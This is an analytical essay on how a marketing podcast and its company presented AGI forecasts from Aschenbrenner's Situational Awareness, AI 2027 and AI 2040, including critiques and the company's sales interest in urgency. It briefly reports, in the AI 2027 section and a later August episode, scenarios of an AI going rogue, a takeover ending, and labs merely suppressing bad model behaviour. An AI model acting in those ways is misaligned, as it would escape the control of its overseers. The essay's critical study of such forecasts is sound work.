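Roetzer and Kaput recorded an 18-minute discussion of the essays on 11 June 2024, a week after publication. In the transcript, Marketing AI Institute's *The AI Show Episode 102*, Kaput introduces the thesis accurately and attributes it to Aschenbrenner throughout. He mentions the warning that a US-China race could end in all-out war and adds, "So, you know, that's fun." He says he is only about halfway through the essays, which seem "really, really good", and asks Roetzer how seriously to take them.

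Roetzer began by saying that he and Kaput listen both to optimists who want to accelerate AI at all costs and to "doomers" who expect a catastrophe, and generally end up "in the realist realm". He then vouched for Aschenbrenner, calling him "obviously a genius" and stressing that he had worked at OpenAI. These are good reasons to read the essays, but Aschenbrenner could still have extended a trend too far.

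Roetzer was also excited that Situational Awareness matched his timeline from episode 87, and later said the essays were "reinforcing" it. The essays support his timeline less than he suggested, because both forecasts rest on scaling laws and on the confidence of people at the labs. Kaput pointed out how small that community is, noting that Avital Balwit had advised Aschenbrenner on his essays. The hosts had recently discussed Balwit's own essay about her last five years of work. Roetzer guessed that the people praising Aschenbrenner's essays online went to the same private parties.

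Much of Roetzer's recap closely follows the summaries that open Aschenbrenner's chapters. He explained what an order of magnitude is and gave the conclusion, but left out the yearly growth rates and the total used to reach it.

Near the end of the segment, he said a 30% chance that Aschenbrenner was right would be "good enough for me", and even 10% would justify looking into the possibility aggressively. He then said the chance was higher, "probably at least a 50 50 chance", though he applied that figure to "the direction he's saying this goes". The figure makes more sense for the direction than for the whole argument. Aschenbrenner predicts AGI by 2027, an intelligence explosion, superintelligence by 2030 and a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. If each had an 80% chance, given that those listed before it came true, the chance of all four would be only 41%.

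Roetzer hedged in other places too. He said that some people would find the talk of the free world's survival "a little much, and it may be". He wanted democratic societies to lead, whereas Aschenbrenner had written that America must. Near the end, he said that everything in the essays was plausible if the scaling laws "stay true". But in the same passage he said "I honestly don't disagree with any of it" and added that nothing had struck him as an exaggeration, so a listener could reasonably conclude either that he had reservations or that he agreed with the essays.

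His firmest statement was that the United States should start a programme on the scale of Apollo "and beyond", spending trillions of dollars over five to ten years on chips, energy and data centres. He thought it would regret not doing so within three to five years. He said Apollo had taken 6% of the federal budget at its peak, and that 6% would not be enough now. By his own figures, though, it probably would be, since 6% of the $6.5 trillion he gave for annual federal spending is $390 billion, or about $2 trillion to $4 trillion over five to ten years.

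### The company's article

Marketing AI Institute also turned the segment into an article, *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Drops Bombshell AGI Predictions*, whose full headline adds "And They're Terrifying". Roetzer had used that word on air about the poor security at AI labs that Aschenbrenner described, but the headline applies it to the predictions. The article opens with a warning that AGI "could mean the end of the world as we know it", which neither host had said in the segment.

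The article omits Roetzer's odds, his remark that parts of the essays may be "a little much", his condition that the scaling laws hold, and Aschenbrenner's caveat about error bars. It includes some cautious wording, such as a concession that the predictions "may sound far-fetched".

The article also credits Aschenbrenner with the plan for an Apollo-scale project with trillions in funding. On air, Roetzer presented both the Apollo comparison and the call for trillions as his own view. He proposed paying for infrastructure so that American companies can prosper, whereas the Aschenbrenner passage he had read out predicted that the national security state would take charge of AGI because no start-up could handle it. The article then quotes Roetzer's call for trillions, so he seems to be endorsing Aschenbrenner's proposal when the proposal was his own.

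The article gives the impression that Aschenbrenner is a genius with inside knowledge who expects superintelligence by 2030, that Roetzer believes him, and that the only open question is whether governments will act in time. It omits that Roetzer's estimate left up to an even chance that Aschenbrenner was wrong. It also omits Roetzer's most useful point for a business audience, that a company can plan for a forecast without believing it.

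### Objections and replies

Kannegieter (2024) published one of the most thorough early critiques, *AI Timelines and National Security*, on the national security site Lawfare in August 2024. Kannegieter first objects to the comparison with schoolchildren. GPT-4 could write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, which few teenagers can do, but no one could trust it not to invent court cases in a legal brief. If models and people have such different strengths, another jump of the same size need not produce an expert. Aschenbrenner concedes that the comparison is "difficult and flawed", but he can reply that AI only has to be good at AI research to start the feedback loop, even if it lacks many ordinary human skills.

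Kannegieter also argued that language models cannot reason. He noted that GPT-4 never got above 10% accuracy in arithmetic once numbers had five digits, and that the best model scored 43% on a set of abstract puzzles where humans average 84%. This objection is much less convincing now, because the first reasoning models came out the following month, using roughly the remedy Aschenbrenner had proposed, and AI has since solved hundreds of open mathematical problems.

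The objection about data has held up better. Kannegieter cited estimates that high-quality public text could run out by about 2028, and pointed out that much expert knowledge was never written down. Aschenbrenner acknowledges the shortage himself, but answers that insiders are optimistic and that DeepMind's AlphaGo became superhuman at Go by playing against itself. But as Kannegieter replied, every game of Go has a clear winner, and most work has no such test. AI's rapid progress in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, is consistent with both views.

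Errors are another problem for long tasks. Kannegieter argued that an AI researcher that sometimes invents results and then builds on them would soon be useless. Aschenbrenner mentions hallucinations only once. Even if each step is 99% reliable, a 100-step task has only a 37% chance of containing no mistakes. Aschenbrenner's best reply is that models can learn to notice and correct their own errors, so a mistake at one step doesn't have to ruin the rest.

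Aschenbrenner credits his friend James Bradbury with an objection to the intelligence explosion. Tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning, yet they contribute little to progress at the leading labs, which suggests that computing power matters more than the number of researchers. Aschenbrenner answers that automated researchers would waste far less computing power because they would choose experiments better and avoid bugs. He says colleagues at the labs agreed that this alone could cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. That makes a speed-up plausible, but the top of the range only just reaches the tenfold gain he needs.

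Kannegieter's last concern applies most directly to Roetzer's reasoning. He warned that leaders who believe the next few years will decide an existential race can justify almost anything to win it, while an extra decade would allow time for safety research and for building trust between countries. How likely a forecast must be to justify an action therefore depends on how much harm the action would do if the forecast is wrong. A 30% chance is enough to justify training staff or drawing up a contingency plan, but Roetzer also applied those odds to trillions in public spending, which needs a much stronger case.

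Roetzer raised some obstacles himself, mainly shortages of energy, electricity and data centre sites, and treated these as reasons for the government to spend. The segment mentions the idea that deep learning will hit a wall, but only to say that insiders do not expect it. The hosts did not discuss the shortage of data, hallucinations, the comparison with schoolchildren or the limits on automated research.

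They also left out Aschenbrenner's financial interest. He was launching an investment fund based on his thesis, as Kannegieter pointed out. Roetzer said he had heard all of Dwarkesh Podcast's interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, whose chapter list includes "Launching an AGI hedge fund". He even praised a passage in which, by his paraphrase, Aschenbrenner accuses the accelerationists of just wanting to make money. Kaput and Roetzer should have told listeners that Aschenbrenner stood to profit if investors believed his argument, though that does not make the argument wrong.

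### The fund and the forecast in 2026

The fund, also called Situational Awareness, managed more than $1.5 billion by October 2025, according to Fortune (2025). *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026) reported that its assets peaked at $45 billion in July 2026 and fell to around $10 billion by the end of that month. *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026) describes how AI shares dropped on worries about capital spending and borrowing costs, and lenders then demanded cash. The fund sold the stocks it had bought with borrowed money to the investment firm Citadel. It returned to investing with a $400 million bet in early August, according to *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026). Later that month, *Feds Investigating Wall Street Bro After His AI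 Hedge Fund Imploded Spectacularly* (Landymore, 2026) reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating.

The fund's collapse is weak evidence about AGI. Son cites reports of leverage of up to 400%. If that means the fund's holdings were worth four times its own capital, a 25% fall in their price would wipe out that capital, even if the shares later recovered. The fund's earlier gains of more than 1,000% were also weak evidence, because chip makers' shares can rise sharply without AGI being close.

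The hosts returned to Aschenbrenner for about two and a half minutes in episode 230, in August 2026. SmarterX titled the segment "Situational Awareness Fund Implodes" and linked to two articles about the fund's backers and Citadel's purchase. Earlier in the episode, Roetzer relayed Hassabis's view that AGI could arrive as soon as 2030, three years after Aschenbrenner's date.

Aschenbrenner's projection runs to the end of 2027, so that date has not passed. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his dated forecasts, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, where commercial deals and looser export controls differ from the security response he expected. He was also right about the direction of unhobbling, as models now reason at length and operate computers.

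He had anticipated that the economic effects would lag because companies would have to rebuild their workflows to use the models available before the drop-in remote worker. He wrote that much of the value might therefore arrive in a sudden jump once that worker existed. The small effect on employment so far is consistent with this, but someone who expected AGI much later would also predict it. A better test is whether AI can do an AI researcher's whole job by the end of 2027.

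Informed people still disagree about that. In November, the blogger Zvi (2026) wrote in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, but also might not. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports a debate between Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, and Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and he expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil puts the chance of the explosion at about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

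Both men think either probability is high enough that society needs a serious plan. Erdil's 20% is below the 30% that Roetzer called good enough in 2024, but twice the 10% at which Roetzer wanted people to start assessing the possibility.

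## AI 2027, AI 2040 and how urgently listeners are told to act

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI over safety concerns and now leads the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios of how AI could develop. Roetzer and Kaput discussed its work in April 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. Over that period, the group moved its predicted dates later and then earlier again. Each time, Roetzer told companies to prepare, and in December he argued that the date made no difference to them.

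### AI 2027 in episode 143

Kaput introduced the group's new scenario, *AI 2027*, on 4 April 2025. According to Marketing AI Institute's transcript, he described a story in which AI agents work like junior employees by mid-2025 and replace entry-level coders by late 2026. By 2027 the United States and China are in an arms race. An invented company's model, Agent-1, eventually develops into Agent-4, which makes a year's worth of breakthroughs every week and is close to going rogue. Kaput mentioned critics who called the project fearmongering, and he quoted Kokotajlo's prediction of agents "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". He then asked Roetzer whether the predictions were credible and whether telling them as a story would help or harm.

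Roetzer began with a "reader beware" warning, saying he wouldn't recommend *AI 2027* to everybody because it could overwhelm people without a technical background and feed their fears. He suggested starting with Roose's *New York Times* article about it. He also said he had read only the first 15 or 20 pages properly and scanned the rest.

Roetzer was less clear about how credible he found AI 2027. He thought nothing in the scenario was "that crazy" and said that all of it could happen by 2027, but that this "doesn't mean it's probable". He called its authors' position extreme and noted that Kokotajlo had put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. He gave no odds of his own, so his view could mean a 2% chance or a 40% chance. The difference matters to a company because Roetzer had said of Aschenbrenner's essays that a 10% chance justified looking into the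 possibility and that 30% was good enough for him.

He had been much warmer about those essays ten months earlier, although they too predicted AGI by 2027 and then an intelligence explosion. The dates therefore can't explain the cooler reception of *AI 2027*, but the endings probably do. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, summarise *AI 2027* as ending in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, while Aschenbrenner's essays ended with a race that America could win.

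Roetzer also complained that people who write such scenarios struggle to imagine a slower course, in which a few companies have powerful AI and the world just goes on. This was a little unfair to the group. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, explains that they knew a detailed story was less likely to come true than a vague one, but thought specific hypotheses were valuable even if any particular one was unlikely. The scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing, but his median had moved later by the time they published. Lifland recalls in a later update from the AI Futures Project that his own median for an AI that codes better than any human was 2030. Still, a listener who heard Kokotajlo's quotation would reasonably have taken the story as the group's central forecast.

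Roetzer's main worry was that chief executives would "pull back" if someone showed them this scenario, because most, he said, were still working out how to use ChatGPT themselves. Kaput imagined a marketing leader at a healthcare company struggling to get ChatGPT approved, and Roetzer joked that you wouldn't want to link to *AI 2027* in that pitch. Roetzer would have preferred scenarios for particular fields, such as law, healthcare or manufacturing.

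Kaput's article about the episode, *A New Forecast Predicts AGI Could Arrive by 2027*, published by Marketing AI Institute, carries the same message. He told readers just getting up to speed on AI that they "may want to hold off" and suggested that most organisations stay focused on more immediate uses. The article is much calmer than the institute's "terrifying" one on Aschenbrenner.

This is good advice for someone who needs a software budget approved. It fits less well with what Roetzer had urged companies to do in March, which was to build scenarios of possible futures and make contingency plans. *AI 2027* is one of the most detailed scenarios available, and the people responsible for such plans should read it, even if they reject most of it.

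### The delay and its reversal

On 1 December 2025, Kaput reported that Kokotajlo and Lifland had revised their AI 2027 forecasts because progress seemed slower than their model had predicted. Kokotajlo now expected AGI around 2030. Lifland said 2027 was still possible but gave a median of roughly 2030. According to SmarterX's transcript of episode 183, Kaput then said that the AI sceptic Gary Marcus had declared the doomsday scenario officially postponed and complained that the United States was building national strategy around a fantasy. Kaput also said that a White House adviser wanted the project retracted or renamed.

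The delay sounded bigger than it was, because both authors had already expected AI to progress more slowly than it does in their story. Roetzer took it as evidence that nobody really knows when AGI will arrive, and said this was why he gives a range, such as 2026 or 2027 to 2030.

Then he told listeners that the date "really doesn't matter" to their companies. Even if every lab shut down that day, leaving only the current models, he said, "everything changes anyway". He warned against thinking "I've got a few years now" and urged people to get ahead of everyone else, then bring the others along. Otherwise, he said, AGI would surprise them as ChatGPT had, after years of warning.

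Kaput strengthened the warning in Marketing AI Institute's December article. He called waiting for an AGI benchmark "a strategic error" and wrote that by the time disruption is undeniable, it will likely be too late to catch up. Roetzer had not said that, and it is hard to reconcile with his view that companies adopt AI slowly. If most competitors are only starting to adopt AI, a company that begins a year late can probably still catch up.

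The episode also gave too little support for Roetzer's claim that today's models would change everything. Earlier in the show, Kaput had introduced a study from MIT and Oak Ridge National Laboratory with the headline finding that current AI could replace 11.7% of the US workforce. Roetzer, who had read the full report, corrected the headline. The figure measures how far AI's technical abilities overlap with the skills that employers pay for, and the researchers say it does not predict job losses. He was right, but the same caution applies to his own claim. A model's abilities don't determine how companies use it, and the employment figures for 2026 show a much smaller change than his claim suggests.

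By the following spring the forecast had moved again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The Automated Coder is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Their medians for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also moved about a year and a half earlier. The main reason was coding agents. Kokotajlo and Lifland now thought that the length of the coding tasks AI can complete was doubling every four to four and a half months, instead of every five and a half.

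In the summer the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts slightly again and added a simpler forecasting method based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was currently 2 and thought the excess over 1 was doubling every five months. He expected the Automated Coder to arrive when uplift reached about 20. Growing the excess from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028. Forecasts based on the length of coding tasks and on AI companies' revenue gave similar dates. That agreement is mildly reassuring, but the forecasters chose the inputs themselves and admit they may have favoured their existing views.

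They also found that events were moving at about 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. The chapter on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", had been close. The chapter on mid-2026 was less accurate, because the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects as it did in the scenario. By the November debate with Erdil, Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027.

The December delay lasted about four months. A manager who had put off AI plans because of it would have had to reconsider in April. This supports Roetzer's warning against relaxing whenever a forecast moves later, but it is also a reason not to rush whenever one moves earlier.

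### AI 2040 in episode 225

The group's next scenario, the 90-page *AI 2040: Plan A*, recommends that the United States and China agree on a verified slowdown, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade of safety work rather than within the next few years. Rodriguez and Cox describe it as what the team thinks should happen instead of the ending of *AI 2027*.

Roetzer and Kaput made AI 2040 a main topic of episode 225 in July 2026. SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040* reports that Roetzer found the early chapters entirely believable. In the chapter on 2027, 165 million American workers share the economy with millions of AI agents, and Congress passes a transparency law that changes little. "None of this is far-fetched at all," he said. By 2028 in the scenario, most white-collar professions involve managing agents, and AI is the biggest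 issue in the presidential election. Roetzer said the change in white-collar work would absolutely happen, and he also expects AI to be the biggest election issue.

The candidates in the story choose among five plans. Besides Plan A, these are a US-led coalition against China, strict safety rules that use up America's lead, a race with light regulation, and a global moratorium. Roetzer's verdict on Plan A was "Sounds great, does not seem like a viable option in my opinion." He gave no detailed argument in the article, but doubt about the deal is reasonable. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo himself has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it.

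Roetzer called anything after 2028 complete guesswork. That cutoff is generous, because the end of 2028 was 29 months away and in January he had put the limit of foresight at three to six months. His prediction that AI would play a role in the 2026 midterms was well within that range and came true, but he has much less basis for his certainty about most white-collar jobs in 2028.

SmarterX advised readers to treat the 2027 and 2028 chapters as a planning horizon, and warned that hiring plans and budgets built only around headcount were "already out of date". It correctly introduced the document as a recommendation, but later told readers they did not have to "buy the 2040 forecast", though the group makes no such forecast. The group's medians are much earlier, and the article mentions neither the December delay nor its reversal, so someone who had read only SmarterX's articles could think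 the group had moved its forecast from 2027 to 2030 and then to 2040.

SmarterX had by now become much less worried about frightening executives. In April 2026 Roetzer and Kaput had listed a cultural "vibe shift" around AGI among the ten main trends of the previous three months. That summer, the company used Roetzer's newsletter to tell executives that they needed "deep situational awareness" of AI's capabilities and their effect on work. Roetzer came closer to the AI Futures Project's worries in an August episode, when he said, according to SmarterX's transcript, that labs were struggling to control very powerful models and had only suppressed bad behaviour that could return.

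### What companies should do

Roetzer's fullest list of actions for listeners is in Marketing AI Institute's transcript of episode 141. Some of the steps depend more than others on when AGI arrives.

| Step | What Roetzer proposed | Does the date of AGI matter? |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | Learn what AI can do and teach colleagues | Hardly, because current tools repay the effort |
| AI council | Oversee pilots, policies on generative AI and changes to how people work | Hardly |
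| Impact assessment | Estimate how exposed each job is as models improve | Somewhat, because exposure grows over time |
| AI roadmap | Plan projects, staff and technology, and keep revising the plan | Yes, for anything more than a year or so ahead |
| AGI Horizons team | Have a few insiders and outside advisers track AGI and plan for several futures | Yes, this is the team's purpose |

He considers literacy by far the most important. He also advised people with full-time jobs to become the expert on a topic or two, such as energy or search marketing, rather than follow everything as he does. Whole industries could also form councils, as his company had done for marketing with Google Cloud.

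He gave this list with his reassurance that AGI would disrupt industries slowly, and added that there was still time to shape the outcome. He also said that if the labs were right, the changes could begin within one to two years. The two timelines are compatible, since a technology can arrive quickly and spread slowly, but listeners could use them to justify very different levels of effort.

A week or two later, a listener asked how anyone can prepare for AGI, short of a universal basic income or a new economic system. Roetzer called basic income "the lazy person's answer", because nobody had worked out what would happen to people who received a cheque but had no job or purpose. He had little confidence that the labs or the government would solve the problem. "My only answer is we have no idea," he said, and he recommended that people take the next step to educate themselves. Kaput called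 that a pretty good answer. It was honest, but it didn't address most of the listener's question.

### Whether the date matters

Roetzer argues that preparing for AGI leaves a company better placed either way, because models will keep improving whatever people call them. He is right about training. A course costs a few hundred dollars and takes several hours, and the skills are useful with current software even if AGI doesn't arrive until 2045. The same goes for a policy on what data employees may paste into a chatbot, and neither step would have to be undone if AGI came late.

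The argument fails when a decision takes years to pay off. Suppose a firm loses money on each junior analyst for two years and needs four more to earn it back, so that it breaks even in 2033 on someone hired in 2027. If AI can do an analyst's work by 2029, the firm should hire fewer juniors. If that takes until 2040, a firm that stopped hiring will be short of experienced analysts through much of the 2030s. No single policy is best in both cases, so the firm has to estimate how likely each one is. Signing a long office lease or building a factory raises the same problem.

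A child who is 12 in 2026 will finish a first degree in about 2036, after every date in Roetzer's range but well before the expert survey's median of 2050. In episode 183, Roetzer wondered whether the skills students leave college with after four or six years are still relevant, and Kaput added that schools have to plan a curriculum at least a year ahead. Telling parents to act with urgency doesn't help them choose between long professional training and a shorter course.

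This reasoning also leaves managers with no practical reason to follow AGI forecasts. If a company should do the same things whether AGI comes in 2027, in 2030 or decades from now, no forecast can change its decision. Roetzer might reply that forecasts get people's attention, and they probably do. But if forecasts serve to motivate people, an accurate one would be no more useful than an alarming one.

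The company does give advice that depends on dates. A firm should drop budgets based only on headcount if agents will soon do much of its work, but keep them for a while if they won't. The AGI Horizons team is best placed to handle this, since Roetzer wants it to ask what his timeline would mean for the business if it were "directionally true". He did not say what the team would have to observe before the company changed course. The team could decide that in advance, for example by agreeing to cut junior hiring only once AI reliably completes a week of the firm's own work without correction.

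### The company's interest in urgency

Roetzer's company sells what he recommends most. Episode 143, which includes the *AI 2027* segment, opens with more than two minutes about the company's annual marketing conference in Cleveland, including workshops that he and Kaput would lead and a reminder that the price would rise on 26 April. The episode's web page adds a discount code. About 1,100 people had attended the year before, and Roetzer hoped for 1,500. Episode 183 advertises $100 off AI Academy, the company's range of courses, certificates and memberships. In that episode's AGI segment, he referred paying Academy members to a course on his AI timeline that he had recorded in September, which he called "a fresher look". He pointed other listeners to an older version of the forecast, from March. The August 2026 episode advertised the conference again.

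A forecast of early AGI encourages people to take courses, and so does the claim that they should act urgently even when the forecast date moves later. The second claim suits a training company better because no news about AI can weaken it. Roetzer's concern about chief executives pulling back from AI also fits the company's interests, since an executive who gives up on AI won't pay to train staff in it.

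The advice could be right even though Roetzer sells AI training. Every month he teaches a free introductory class and a free class on scaling AI, and he gives away newsletters and planning guides. These bring in customers, but someone can take the classes and never buy anything. He also admits uncertainty more often than a salesman needs to, and he steered nervous listeners away from the most frightening scenario of 2025. The case for basic training is strong enough that a listener could accept it and buy training from someone else.

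SmarterX's own research warrants more caution. The company's article on *AI 2040* cites its 2026 State of AI for Business Report, which has more than 2,100 responses. Of the professionals surveyed, 71% believe AI will eliminate more jobs than it creates over the next three years and 13% expect the opposite, but only 20% are actively concerned about their own role. SmarterX concludes that the workforce "already senses the future this scenario describes".

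A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of only about two percentage points, but the article does not explain how SmarterX found its respondents. The company reaches more than 100,000 professionals through its newsletters, courses and events. If many of the respondents came from that audience, the 71% partly measures how many people agree with a message they had already heard from Roetzer. A larger sample would not fix this. Roetzer acknowledged the problem in December, when he called a poll with 95 responses informal and said that even several hundred would only tell him about his own audience.

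The gap between 71% and 20% is also not that strange. The question was whether AI will eliminate more jobs than it creates. Someone who expects a net loss of 3% of jobs would answer yes, and can still have good reason to feel safe at work.
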